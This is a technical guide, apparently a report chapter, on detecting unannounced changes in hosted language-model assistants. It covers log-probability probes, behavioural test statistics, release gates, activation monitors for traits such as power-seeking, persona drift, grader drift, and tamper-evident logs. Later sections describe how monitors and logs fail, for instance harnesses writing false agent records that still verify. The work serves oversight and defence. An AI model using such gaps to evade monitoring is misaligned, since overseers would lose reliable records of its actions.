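The daily probe can be very cheap. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities that a model computes for its next token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses these values to detect a change in the model from a single token of output.

The numbers vary slightly between identical requests, because the provider's computers process each request alongside others and may send it to different hardware. A single comparison is therefore not enough, and the method compares averages:

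1. Send the model the letter "x" and ask for one token of reply, with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. APIs that support this return between 5 and 20 of them.
2. Repeat the request until there is a set of samples from before and after the moment in question. The laboratory tests used ten on each side.
3. Average each token's log probability within each set. If a token is missing from one sample, use the lowest value in that sample, since the true value cannot be higher.
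4. Take the difference between the two averages for each token, ignore the sign, and average the differences. With *n* tokens and averages *aᵢ* and *bᵢ*, the result is *S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*|.
5. Shuffle all the samples into two random groups many times and calculate *S* for each shuffle. The share of shuffles with an *S* at least as large as the real one is the p-value. A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a gap.

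Suppose two tokens average −0.20 and −1.80 on Monday, and −0.50 and −1.20 on Tuesday. The differences are 0.30 and 0.60, so *S* is 0.45. If 3 of 1,000 shuffles reach 0.45, the p-value is 0.003.

A log-keeper who runs the test every day with a p-value threshold of 0.01 will get about three or four false alarms a year, even if the model never changes. The log-keeper should choose a stricter threshold or repeat the test on new samples before writing an entry.

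Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. It scored 0.915 at separating altered models from unaltered ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It detected changes as small as one step of ordinary fine-tuning, but did much worse on LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that changes the weights far less. At the GPT-4.1 prices they give, one request an hour costs $0.14 a year.

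They then sent hourly requests for more than four months to 189 endpoints, each of which was one model as served by one company. They compared each run of 24 samples with the next 24, and flagged a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This strict rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them in open-weight models. That is 0.86 a year per endpoint, but the rate was 2.2 for Fireworks and zero for the 19 OpenAI endpoints tracked.

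Nobody has confirmed any of the 37. When Chauvin and colleagues asked about some of the earlier ones, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. A customer with a notice clause would have had better grounds to insist on an answer.

The method cannot show what changed or whether it matters to users. On one model served by Chutes, only the text of the tokens changed, not their probabilities, which was probably a superficial difference in how the software splits up words. An alarm is a reason to run a behavioural test set, which can show whether the assistant's stance has changed.

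### What other tests can find

Chauvin and colleagues compared their method with two others that need only the text of the replies. Model Equality Testing sends 25 prompts, collects 50-token replies and tests whether two sets of replies come from the same distribution. The other sends 100 multiple-choice algebra questions from the MMLU benchmark and compares the share of correct answers to each question.

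| Method | Laboratory score | Yearly cost of sampling every hour | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 | Changes that leave the first token alone |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 | A new tone that leaves the answers correct |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 | Small changes to the weights |

The margins of error for log-probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the clearest advantage of tracking is its lower cost. DailyBench, a monitoring project that ran a set of benchmarks on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

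The cheap method works only on endpoints that return log probabilities, and only 164 of the 710 that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did so. Providers can also make the requests more expensive. On 24 September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. At the same prices, that would raise the yearly cost to about $1.70. A provider that recognised the probes could also answer them with the old model, although it would risk its reputation.

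Another approach is to monitor the reasoning that an agent writes before it acts. *Recursive Governance* proposes converting each piece of reasoning into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and comparing the average of up to 500 approved examples with the average of the 100 most recent ones. The alarm threshold has to reflect both sample sizes, because random variation in the comparison is proportional to 1/500 + 1/100, or 0.012. Setting the threshold by comparing two halves of the 500 examples gives 1/250 + 1/250, or 0.008, which makes the threshold too low. In a simulation with artificial vectors, this mistake set off alarms for about 90 percent of unchanged agents in the highest risk tier. Even with a well-set threshold, the method depends on the model's written reasoning, which does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

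All of these tests can miss a change that affects only a consumer app. Chauvin and colleagues cite the Grok incidents of 2025 as one reason for their work, but the altered prompts belonged to the bot on X. A request to xAI's API would not normally contain that bot's prompt, so probing the API would probably not have revealed the change. To catch such a change, a tester has to ask questions in the app itself and compare the replies over time. A probe that sends only the letter "x" is also unlikely to reveal a new filter for messages about suicide, or a rule that sends long questions to another model.

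It is also uncertain how well log-probability tracking detects a changed system prompt on an API. Chauvin and colleagues list system prompt changes among those they want to catch, but they altered their test models only by fine-tuning, deleting weights and adding random noise.

### Terms of service that restrict testing

A deployer should check that its contract allows these tests. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers have terms that may restrict them. Cohere prohibits use of its service for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI place restrictions on using their services to build competing products, and a provider could interpret these to cover benchmarking. The risk under those clauses seems small, because a bank that checks whether its own assistant has changed is hardly a competitor, but it is larger under Cohere's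 wording, which mentions benchmarking explicitly.

Providers enforce such terms. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause on competing products. According to press reports at the time, benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. Testers might have to disclose their methods, notify the provider and have no commercial purpose. The ban on commercial purposes could exclude many of the companies that need a change log, since a deployer tests the provider's model to protect its own business. A deployer is better off with an explicit contractual right to probe the model, keep the results and show them to a regulator or court.

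### How to write an inferred change

An inferred change is a log entry for an unannounced change that someone detected by testing. It can use the same form as any other entry, but several fields need different content.

The log should record the time of a change as a window that starts when a test last gave the old result and ends when a test first gave the new one. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), from a service that tracks companies' published documents, gives only 19 August 2026 as both the detection date and the effective date of a change to an OpenAI safety page. The published comparison uses versions from 2 June and 19 August, each with a hash. The tracker may have checked the page many times between those dates, but the record does not give the last time it found the old text, so a reader cannot tell whether the change happened on 19 August or some weeks earlier.

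The actor and authority fields should both read "unknown" rather than name the provider, because a host, a gateway or the integrator's own settings could also have caused the shift. The entry can still name the endpoint that staff tested, and it should list the components that could explain the result.

The log should rate confidence that something changed separately from confidence in the suspected cause, because a log-keeper might have strong statistical evidence of a change and no idea what caused it. It should also define its ratings. For example, "high" could mean that the result held on new samples and with a second prompt.

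The entry should also link to the raw test results and any correspondence with the provider. If the provider later confirms the change, the deployer should record the confirmation in a new entry, so that the original still shows what the deployer knew at the time. This may matter if someone asks why the deployer did not act sooner.

### ChatGPT's swearing in August 2026

In August 2026, users complained that ChatGPT had started swearing much more. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs*, an editor at the site describes ChatGPT using the f-word before he did in a conversation about a television series. Another user got an expletive in a recipe. Jordan News' *ChatGPT uses profanity more frequently as users notice sudden shift*, which relays a Business Insider report, says that nobody had a clear explanation and that OpenAI declined to comment.

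Several changes could have contributed:

- New models. On 6 August, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), free users got GPT-5.6 Luna as their default model and paying subscribers got an updated GPT-5.6 Sol. Business Insider found that the rise in swearing roughly coincided with the move to Luna.
- A revised policy. Phonandroid's *ChatGPT est de plus en plus grossier* dates a revision of OpenAI's Model Spec to 18 August. The document tells models to avoid swearing by default, but lets context or a user's history override this without an explicit request.
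- Imitation of the user. Some people assumed that ChatGPT was copying their own language. OpenAI had been extending new personalisation features since May, first to paying subscribers, so a wider rollout could have strengthened the effect.
- More conversation. OpenAI also removed the limit on free users' text chats in the August update, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) reports. Longer and more frequent chats would produce more swearing even at an unchanged rate.
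- An unannounced change, for example to ChatGPT's system prompt. There is no public evidence for or against this.

The timing helps only a little in determining whether the policy revision caused the swearing. If the swearing began in early August, it predated the revision, which could not have caused it unless OpenAI had changed the model before publishing the text. But the TechRadar editor, writing in the week of the revision, dated the change to "the last few days". He suggested the Model Spec as an explanation but did not say whether its rule on swearing was new, and he acknowledged that he did not know the cause.

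The model's name would not be enough to identify the version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the August update, states that ChatGPT's chat mode uses the August versions of Sol and Luna, while Codex and Work still use the July versions under the same names. Two colleagues using GPT-5.6 Sol that month could therefore have different models.

Recorded as an inferred change, the case would look like this:

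| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Observed change | ChatGPT swears more in English |
| Time window | Start uncertain; first reports in early or mid-August 2026 |
| Actor and authority | Unknown |
| Possible components | Model, published policy, memory, system prompt; also longer chats |
| Confidence that behaviour changed | Moderate; many similar reports but no known measurement |
| Confidence in any one cause | Low |
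| Provider's response | Declined to comment |
| End of effect | Uncertain; some reports of a decline |

Neither the rise in ChatGPT's swearing nor its decline has been explained. One user quoted in Khaberni's *ChatGPT بات أكثر استخدامًا للألفاظ النابية.. مستخدمون يلاحظون تغيرًا مفاجئًا* thought the swearing was excessive at first and then seemed to ease. OpenAI may have corrected something, or users may have stopped remarking on the swearing.

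OpenAI does not seem to have published an explanation since. Despite its headline, Punto Informatico's *Perché ChatGPT è più volgare?* does not give one and only quotes the Model Spec. In November, TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) covered a report by Vals, a company that tests AI models. The report's author concluded that models swear when they are stuck, and mostly to themselves. This may be part of a wider trend, but it does not easily explain the recipe.

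After people noticed an instruction in the Codex app's system prompt for GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins, OpenAI published an account of how the model had picked up the habit, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. OpenAI explained this habit but not the swearing, so a log-keeper can't count on an explanation in any particular case.

### Suspending an assistant until someone retests it

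A deployer that learns of a provider's change has to decide whether to keep its assistant running. *Recursive Governance* proposes suspending a bank's AI agent as soon as its model version changes. Staff then discard the old baseline for its behaviour, retest the agent and build a new baseline. The agent returns to service only if it passes the tests. Software checks the version with the provider every hour for the riskiest agents, and every day or week for others. Nobody may waive the rule for the two highest risk tiers.

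This would stop an untested model from making credit decisions or trades. But the check relies on the version the provider reports, so it would miss a silent update. If a deployer also suspended its assistant for every inferred change, it would do so a little under once a year for each endpoint at the average rate Chauvin and colleagues found, and more than twice a year for each endpoint at Fireworks. Agents that share a model would all stop at once. The proposal has been tested only in a simulation without a language model, so its effect on a real service is unknown.

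Suspending an assistant that people rely on can also do harm. Someone who needs debt advice that evening may find no service. Pinning the model to a snapshot avoids most of this harm, because staff can test the new snapshot while users stay on the old one. After a silent update, there may be no old version to return to. The deployer could then send the riskiest conversations to its staff and test the most important behaviours within hours, and suspend the assistant if it fails the tests or if too few staff are available. The log needs an entry for each of these steps, including the return to normal service, because they change who or what answers the user.

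## Measuring whether the stance changed

A retest can show that an update changed an assistant's behaviour only if someone measured that behaviour before the update. Without that baseline, the main evidence of a change is usually what users say.

### What users' reactions can show

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied two updates that upset users. In February 2023 the companion app Replika abruptly removed its chatbots' erotic roleplay. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT, and it was reportedly colder and less flattering than GPT-4o. The researchers classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, Boles reports in the Harvard Gazette article *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026). They compared the 30 days before each update with the 30 days after.

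The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 percent for Replika and from 20 to 33 percent for ChatGPT. Some users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Of the posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20 percent for Replika and 15 percent for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, adds that users who described either chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to express poor mental health and to want the old version back.

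These figures show that the updates distressed some people, but not how the assistants' behaviour changed. One update removed a feature and the other replaced a model, yet the reactions were similar in kind. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from most users when it released GPT-5, so some of the anger may have been about losing the choice of model rather than about GPT-5's manner.

The posts are also a skewed sample, because people choose whether to write on Reddit and those who liked an update had less reason to. De Freitas expects the average person to react less strongly. The researchers classified words and did not assess anyone's health. More posts would not fix these problems, since random error is already small with 54,861. A surge of complaints mainly helps a log-keeper decide when to test and which behaviours to test.

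### Turning a complaint into a rate

"It has become cold" could refer to several behaviours, and a tester has to choose some that people can count.

| What the user may mean | What a tester could count |
|---|---|
| It ignores how I feel | Replies to a distressed message that acknowledge the distress |
| It won't let me talk to anyone | Replies that offer a human adviser and explain how to reach one |
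| It turns me away | Refusals of questions that the assistant is supposed to answer |
| It is curt | Replies that leave out the next step |

The measurement then takes five steps:

1. Choose the behaviours before looking at any results. Otherwise it is tempting to report whichever measure happened to move.
2. Write a fixed set of prompts, based on real enquiries with the personal details removed. Some should not call for the behaviour at all. If every prompt comes from someone in crisis, an assistant that offers an adviser to everybody, including people asking about opening hours, will get a perfect score.
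3. Define the scoring so that two people would usually agree. "The reply is warm" is too vague, but "the reply gives a telephone number or link for an adviser" is workable. Two people can score the same hundred replies separately and rewrite the rule wherever they differ.
4. Run each prompt several times through the whole assistant, with its live settings, because the same prompt can produce different replies.
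5. Store a baseline before every change. It should include the prompts, the full replies, the scores and the configuration identifier.

Keeping the full replies lets someone score them later for a behaviour that nobody thought of at the time. In the constructed bank example, stored replies from before the edit of 5 March would have let staff count how often the assistant offered an adviser, if the test prompts had included customers in difficulty.

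### How many conversations a test needs

Two sets of replies will rarely give exactly the same rate, even from an unchanged assistant. The number of conversations a tester needs depends on the size of the change to be detected. Select Statistics uses this formula in its online calculator:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *n* is the number of conversations for each version, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates before and after the change. *z*₁ depends on the significance level, which is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. At 5 percent, *z*₁ is 1.96. *z*₂ depends on the power, which is the chance of detecting a real change of the stated size. At 80 percent, *z*₂ is 0.84. These levels are conventional and are the defaults for the *power twoproportions* command in the statistics program Stata.

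If an assistant offers a human adviser in 62 percent of test conversations, detecting a fall to 50 percent requires 2.8² × (0.2356 + 0.25) / 0.12² = 264.4, or 265 conversations per version after rounding up. Detecting a fall to 60 percent requires 2.8² × (0.2356 + 0.24) / 0.02², or about 9,300 conversations per version.

The second fall is a sixth of the size of the first, but detecting it takes about 35 times as many conversations because the formula divides by the square of the difference. So a small team can detect large changes in stance but will usually miss small ones. Even with 265 conversations, the test will miss a real fall to 50 percent one time in five. Raising the power to 90 percent takes about 355 conversations.

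Rare behaviours need a different calculation. If a behaviour never appears in *n* independent test replies, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its true rate is about 3/*n*. To rule out a rate as high as the 0.1 percent that the head of Cass gave for Tessa's lapses, a tester would need about 3,000 replies with no lapses.

Repeating a few prompts many times is an easy way to reach these totals, but it covers few situations. Five runs of 53 prompts produce 265 replies, which may be enough to show that the rate changed on those prompts. The assistant may still behave differently on others. For a fixed number of replies, more prompts with fewer runs of each will usually give a better indication of how the assistant behaves with real users.

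### False alarms from repeated testing

A team that tests twenty measures every week at the 5 percent level will get an average of one false alarm a week from an unchanged assistant, or 52 a year. If the measures are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in any week is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Staff who repeatedly investigate and find nothing will probably stop investigating.

The simplest remedy is to divide the significance level by the number of measures, so that each is tested at 0.05/20, or 0.0025. This reduces the average to about 2.6 false alarms a year. It also makes real changes harder to detect, so testing for a fall from 62 to 50 percent requires about 500 conversations per version instead of 265.

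A less strict method is the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The tester sorts the twenty p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.0025, the second with 0.005, and so on up to 0.05. The tester then finds the last p-value that is within its limit and reports that result and all those before it. On average, no more than about 5 percent of the reported changes should be false. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) applied this correction to eleven results about language models that grade other work. One result, with a p-value of about 0.045, would have counted as significant by itself but was not significant after the correction.

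Neither method is enough if someone checks the results continuously and stops at the first alarm. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, found that the common practice of repeating a test at the 5 percent level whenever a new result arrives raised a false alarm on 75 percent of the streams in which nothing had changed.

Li's alternative works like a fair bet. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after every conversation, using factors that average 1 if nothing has changed. With a baseline rate of 60 percent, the tester could multiply the stake by 0.8 whenever the assistant offers an adviser and by 1.3 whenever it does not, since 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1.3 = 1. If the rate stays at 60 percent, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the tester checks it. If the rate falls to 40 percent, the stake will typically reach 20 after about 45 conversations. *Behavioral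 Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses the same kind of test with a fixed set of prompts to monitor hosted models for changes.

For twenty measures, the alarm threshold should be 400 instead of 20. The method also needs an accurate baseline. If the true rate was 55 percent all along, the bet is unfair, and the stake for a single measure has a roughly 60 percent chance of eventually reaching 20 even though nothing has changed.

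### Release gates

A release gate is a rule that blocks an update until the assistant passes a set of tests. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes one for companies that use hosted models. The company writes a "production contract" that states how the assistant must behave, with a measurable threshold for each requirement. It then sorts its test prompts into risk categories and scores each category separately. If any category misses its threshold, the gate holds the update for review.

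Scoring each kind of prompt separately matters because an average can hide a serious loss. Suppose 90 of 100 test prompts are routine and 10 come from people in distress, and the assistant handles 80 percent of each kind well. After an update, it handles 90 percent of the routine prompts well but only 40 percent of those from people in distress. The overall score still rises from 80 to 85 percent.

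Chishti and colleagues tried the framework by hand on seven Claude models through Anthropic's web interface. They wrote 25 prompts for three programming tasks and ran each three to five times. The framework's categories helped them see that the models' database and authentication code remained stable, while their structured output was less reliable. Sonnet 4, for example, wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python.

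The trial was too small to show much more. Chishti and colleagues describe failures without giving pass rates, and acknowledge setting the thresholds by intuition. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next, which they take as a sign of a silent change. But they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so chance could explain the failure equally well. Even at five runs each, 25 prompts give only 125 replies per version. With a baseline of 62 percent, that sample would reliably detect only a fall to about 45 percent or lower.

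The gate should pass an update only if the 95 percent confidence interval for the change in rate excludes any fall larger than the contract allows. Many gates would instead pass an update when a test finds no significant difference, which rewards teams that test very little. Suppose 265 conversations per version give rates of 62 percent before the update and 60 percent after. The difference is not significant, but the interval runs from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 6. If the contract allows a fall of at most 5 points, this result cannot show that the update complies. If the true rate has not changed, a team needs about 1,500 conversations per version for an 80 percent chance of showing compliance.

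### What providers can measure inside the model

A provider can supplement these tests by examining the model's activations. Earlier work on persona vectors showed that fine-tuning can shift activations along directions that correspond to traits. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) used seven such directions, including those for honesty, sycophancy and power-seeking, to monitor models during training.

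Before training began, they found each direction in much the same way as a persona vector. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts and averaged the activations. If **d** is the direction for a trait, **h**₀ the average activation before training and **h** the current one, the shift in that trait is (**h** − **h**₀) · **d**. They then used a statistical model to predict from the seven shifts how often the language model would give misaligned answers.

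The monitor was tested on 468 checkpoints (saved stages of training) from datasets not used to build it. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6 percent of its scored answers were misaligned. The monitor missed 1.8 percent of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0 percent of the safe ones.

Those error rates are low, but they come from four open-weight models with only 7 to 9 billion parameters. Harmless fine-tuning can also shift a model's activations a long way. In two training runs of one Llama model, the activations moved equally far along the main direction of change, but the rates of misaligned answers were 4.0 and 29.2 percent. Telling such cases apart required all seven shifts. Nghiem and colleagues also warn that a new architecture or training method may require recalibration.

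The directions do not always match the traits seen in replies. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compared 24 fine-tuned versions of a small Qwen model. Tests of behaviour suggested that some traits were opposites, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources. But after the researchers removed a shift common to all the fine-tunes, the activations for these traits were no more opposed than those for random pairs. A provider should therefore treat a shift in activations as a reason to test the replies, as Nghiem and colleagues suggest for their monitor. A deployer of a hosted model could ask the provider for these measurements.

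### Drift within a long conversation

An assistant's behaviour can also change during a conversation while the system stays the same. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which a Llama model drifted significantly from its persona within eight rounds of talking to itself. Newer models drift too. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Leins, Haase and colleagues asked four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, to play a student with ADHD in 28-turn conversations. Four models then rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Without intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 near the start to 7.6 at the end.

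Repeating the full persona description during the conversation slowed the later decline by 35 to 38 percent, and a short reminder slowed it by 22 to 27 percent. Instructions that named the specific behaviours to correct slowed it by 87 percent. If an assistant's software inserts such reminders, a change to their wording or timing needs a log entry, like any other prompt edit.

A helpful assistant is closer to a model's usual manner than a simulated student is, so a deployed assistant may drift less. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied the default assistant in three open-weight models in *The Assistant Axis*. They recorded each model's activations as it played up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and as it answered normally. They then subtracted the average for the roles from the average for normal answers, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. Anthropic, which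 employs some of the researchers, says monitoring this axis can reveal when a model starts to drift towards another character.

In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to their usual persona when they helped with coding or writing, but moved much further from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The latest user message predicted the model's position on the axis well, so the subject may matter as much as the length. The position was only moderately correlated with harmful replies (between 0.39 and 0.52), and a model playing an angel was about as far from the assistant as one playing a demon.

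If an assistant's behaviour drifts over the course of a conversation, it can look different from one month to the next even when nobody has changed it. Suppose it offers an adviser in 70 percent of early replies and 40 percent of later ones. If later replies grow from 20 to 50 percent of the total, the overall rate falls from 64 to 55 percent. Testers should therefore compare replies from the same stage of a conversation and include some long conversations in the fixed prompt set.

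### A change in who is using the assistant

The same arithmetic applies when the mix of users changes. A rise in interest rates could bring a debt service more people in distress, and a new advertisement could bring it more people with simple questions. Either would alter the rate of offers in live conversations.

A fixed prompt set avoids this problem because the questions stay the same. If the live rate falls but the rate on the fixed prompts does not, one plausible explanation is that the users have changed. Another is that the prompts no longer resemble what users ask. The tester can check by sorting live conversations by subject and stage and comparing the rates within each group. The fixed set also needs new prompts from time to time, but the old ones should stay in use so that results can still be compared with earlier baselines.

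### When the grader changes

People can score a few hundred replies, but a team that tests every week will probably use a language model as the grader. If the grader changes, the assistant's score can change even when its replies stay the same. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version updates of models that marked essays. The update from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 shifted the severity of the marks by 45 points in one direction, and the update from 4.5 to 4.6 shifted it by 133 points in the other, which could not have been predicted from the first shift.

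Zhang and Yang used old and new versions of three open-weight models to score the same research proposals. They distinguish three ways a grader can change, each with its own remedy.

| What changes | Effect on the scores | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | All scores move up or down together | Convert old scores to the new scale |
| Order | Some items change places in the ranking | Score the old items again |
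| Resolution | Most items get the same score | Do not use the new grader |

The newer Qwen model was mainly more lenient. The newer Mistral model gave 93 percent of proposals the same score, although its written comments were still specific to each proposal. The same model could still tell good code from bad, so teams have to test a grader on their own material. Zhang and Yang propose a trial of about 200 gradings before a new version goes into use. They set the trial's thresholds after seeing some of their data, but the thresholds gave the expected diagnosis on two later pairs of models.

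A tester who has stored replies from two versions of an assistant can have one grader score both sets together before comparing the versions. The tester should keep the grader's prompt and model version fixed throughout and record any change to either in the log, even though users never see the grader.

Continuous monitoring needs an extra check, because the provider of the grading model can update it without notice. At regular intervals, Li has the current grader rescore one item from a fixed set that people have already scored. Changes to the assistant cannot affect these items, so if the grader's scores drift from the human scores, the grader must have changed. When Li replaced one Gemini model with another as the grader, the method correctly attributed the change to the grader in all 60 runs. After a switch to a stricter grading prompt, it did so in 110 of 120. If the assistant and the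 grader change at about the same time, the method attributes the change to the grader alone, so someone still has to rescore the stored replies to find out whether the assistant also changed.

*PromptOps* (2026) points out that even an unchanged grader's agreement with human judgement can fall when users start to raise new kinds of cases. For instance, a grader that learned to recognise offers of an adviser by their telephone numbers might miss an offer to arrange a video call. People should therefore score a small sample of recent replies by hand every few months and compare their scores with the grader's.

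## Keeping a log that other companies can trust

Log entries, like stored replies and test scores, are weak evidence in a dispute if the company that holds them could have changed them. Each company in a deployment chain writes its own part of the log and may have a reason to edit it once a complaint arrives. In the constructed bank example, the integrator recorded that nobody had tested whether the new prompt affected offers of an adviser, and listed the bank's product manager as the approver. If customers complained, the integrator might want to delete the statement about testing, and the bank might want to remove its manager's name.

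Nobody can stop a company from altering files on its own computers, so *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) focuses on detecting tampering rather than preventing it.

### Hash chains and checkpoints

In a hash chain, each entry's hash depends on the entry before it. Software joins the text of the new entry to the previous entry's hash and computes a hash of the result. For entries *e*₁, *e*₂ and *e*₃ and a hash function H:

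*h*₁ = H(*e*₁), *h*₂ = H(*h*₁, *e*₂), *h*₃ = H(*h*₂, *e*₃)

Here is a log with three entries. The codes are invented and much shorter than real hashes.

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New model snapshot adopted | None | 4be1 |
| 2 | Prompt edited; offers of an adviser not tested | 4be1 | 90c7 |
| 3 | New filter added | 90c7 | d25a |

Suppose someone changes "not tested" to "tested" in entry 2. The hash of that entry changes from 90c7 to, say, 17f3, but entry 3 still lists 90c7 as the previous hash. Anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch. Deleting or moving entry 2 would also break the chain.

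A more careful editor can make the chain consistent again by writing 17f3 into entry 3 and recalculating that entry's hash, which becomes 6e08. A computer can do the same for thousands of entries in well under a second. Deleting the last entry is even easier, because no later entry refers to it. Only someone who kept the old final hash, d25a, can tell that the log has changed.

A checkpoint is a signed statement of a log's length and latest hash, in this case "3 entries, d25a". Another party must hold it, because a company that kept its own checkpoints could replace them when it rewrote the log. If the integrator sends each checkpoint to the deployer, the deployer can detect any later change to the entries it covers. The deployer can also detect a backdated approval, because the earlier checkpoint won't cover an entry added later. Entries newer than the last checkpoint aren't protected, so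 with daily checkpoints the integrator could edit an entry undetected for up to a day. The release tool can send a checkpoint with every entry instead.

In some disputes the deployer is the wrong party to hold the checkpoints. If a user complains, the integrator and the deployer may both want to delete an embarrassing entry. Crosby and Wallach deal with this collusion by having whoever submits an entry immediately pass the resulting checkpoint to outside auditors. They also point out that a log isn't tamper-evident unless someone checks it, however well its software works.

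### Merkle trees

A company using a hash chain has to supply everything between an entry and the checkpoint to prove that the entry is in the log. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. Software hashes each entry, then keeps pairing the results and hashing each pair until one hash, the root, is left. With four entries, the root is H(H(*h*₁, *h*₂), H(*h*₃, *h*₄)), where each *h* is now the hash of one entry alone.

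To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the company shows the entry, *h*₄ and the combined hash of the first two entries. The checker calculates *h*₃ from the entry, combines it with *h*₄, combines the result with the other hash, and compares the answer with the root in the checkpoint. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach compare a 3-kilobyte proof from their tree with an 800-megabyte proof from a hash chain.

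They also show how to prove that a log has only grown. Suppose a deployer holds the root from when a log had three entries, and the log now has seven. The integrator sends five hashes: one for entries 1 and 2 together, one each for entries 3 and 4, one for entries 5 and 6 together, and one for entry 7. The deployer can calculate the old root from the first two and the new root from all five. If both match the checkpoints, the first three entries are unchanged.

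Privacy is a better reason than saving space to use a tree for a persona change log. An integrator with fifty clients can keep one log and prove to each client that its entries are there without revealing the other clients' entries. The space saved hardly matters because such a log will rarely reach a million entries.

A dishonest company could still keep two logs, each internally consistent, and show one to its client and the other to a regulator. To expose this, the client and regulator need to compare their checkpoints or rely on a common witness. A draft specification hosted by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 2026) defines a witness as a party other than the log's operator that checks each new checkpoint against earlier ones and keeps or countersigns it. Under *tlog cosignature*, a specification for such countersignatures, a reader can require signatures from several witnesses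 before relying on a proof.

Public logs of the certificates that identify secure websites already use Merkle trees. Under IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), anyone who holds a log's signed timestamp for a certificate can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log. Failure to provide that proof is evidence that the log is not working correctly. An integrator could give its clients a similar signed acknowledgement for every change they approve.

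### What a valid chain does not show

Akhtyamov's simulation of credit checks, published in October 2026, produced unusually complete chained logs, which include the changes the system rejected as well as those it adopted. All 540 logs, containing 43,814 records in total, passed verification. In one run, the log begins with 25 rejections, followed by the repair the system adopted. If somebody else holds a checkpoint, a company with such a log can't quietly delete the options it rejected.

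Akhtyamov wrote and verified the logs himself, so the result shows only that his software chained the records correctly. He also says his method binds "our changes and not the provider's", so every record would still pass verification after a silent update by the provider.

A hash chain can also protect a record that was false from the start. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied harnesses, the programs that run AI agents and record what they do. They added a hash chain to the record of one programming agent, aider, and made its harness write falsehoods. The chain still verified in all 14 runs where the harness left out the model's reply, and in all 14 where it added a sentence the model had never produced.

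They also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework. Thirteen have nothing of the kind, and the other three have only a log that the framework writes. Omissions can happen without bad intent. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects a reply in which the model calls several tools at once, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, its records lacked calls the model had made, yet nothing in them looked wrong.

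Careful reading is a poor safeguard against tampering. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records and asked three language models whether each record had been altered. The model that best told the two kinds apart flagged 49 percent of the altered records and 5 percent of the originals. A majority of three human readers flagged 37 percent of the altered records and 10 percent of the originals.

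Adding a second record worked much better. A separate program, which the harness could not edit, logged every message between the harness and the model, every process started and every file changed. The researchers then compared the two records in both directions. They counted anything missing from the harness's record as an omission, and anything found only there as an invention or an alteration. On runs with a third company's model, with all the rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of the 84 unaltered records.

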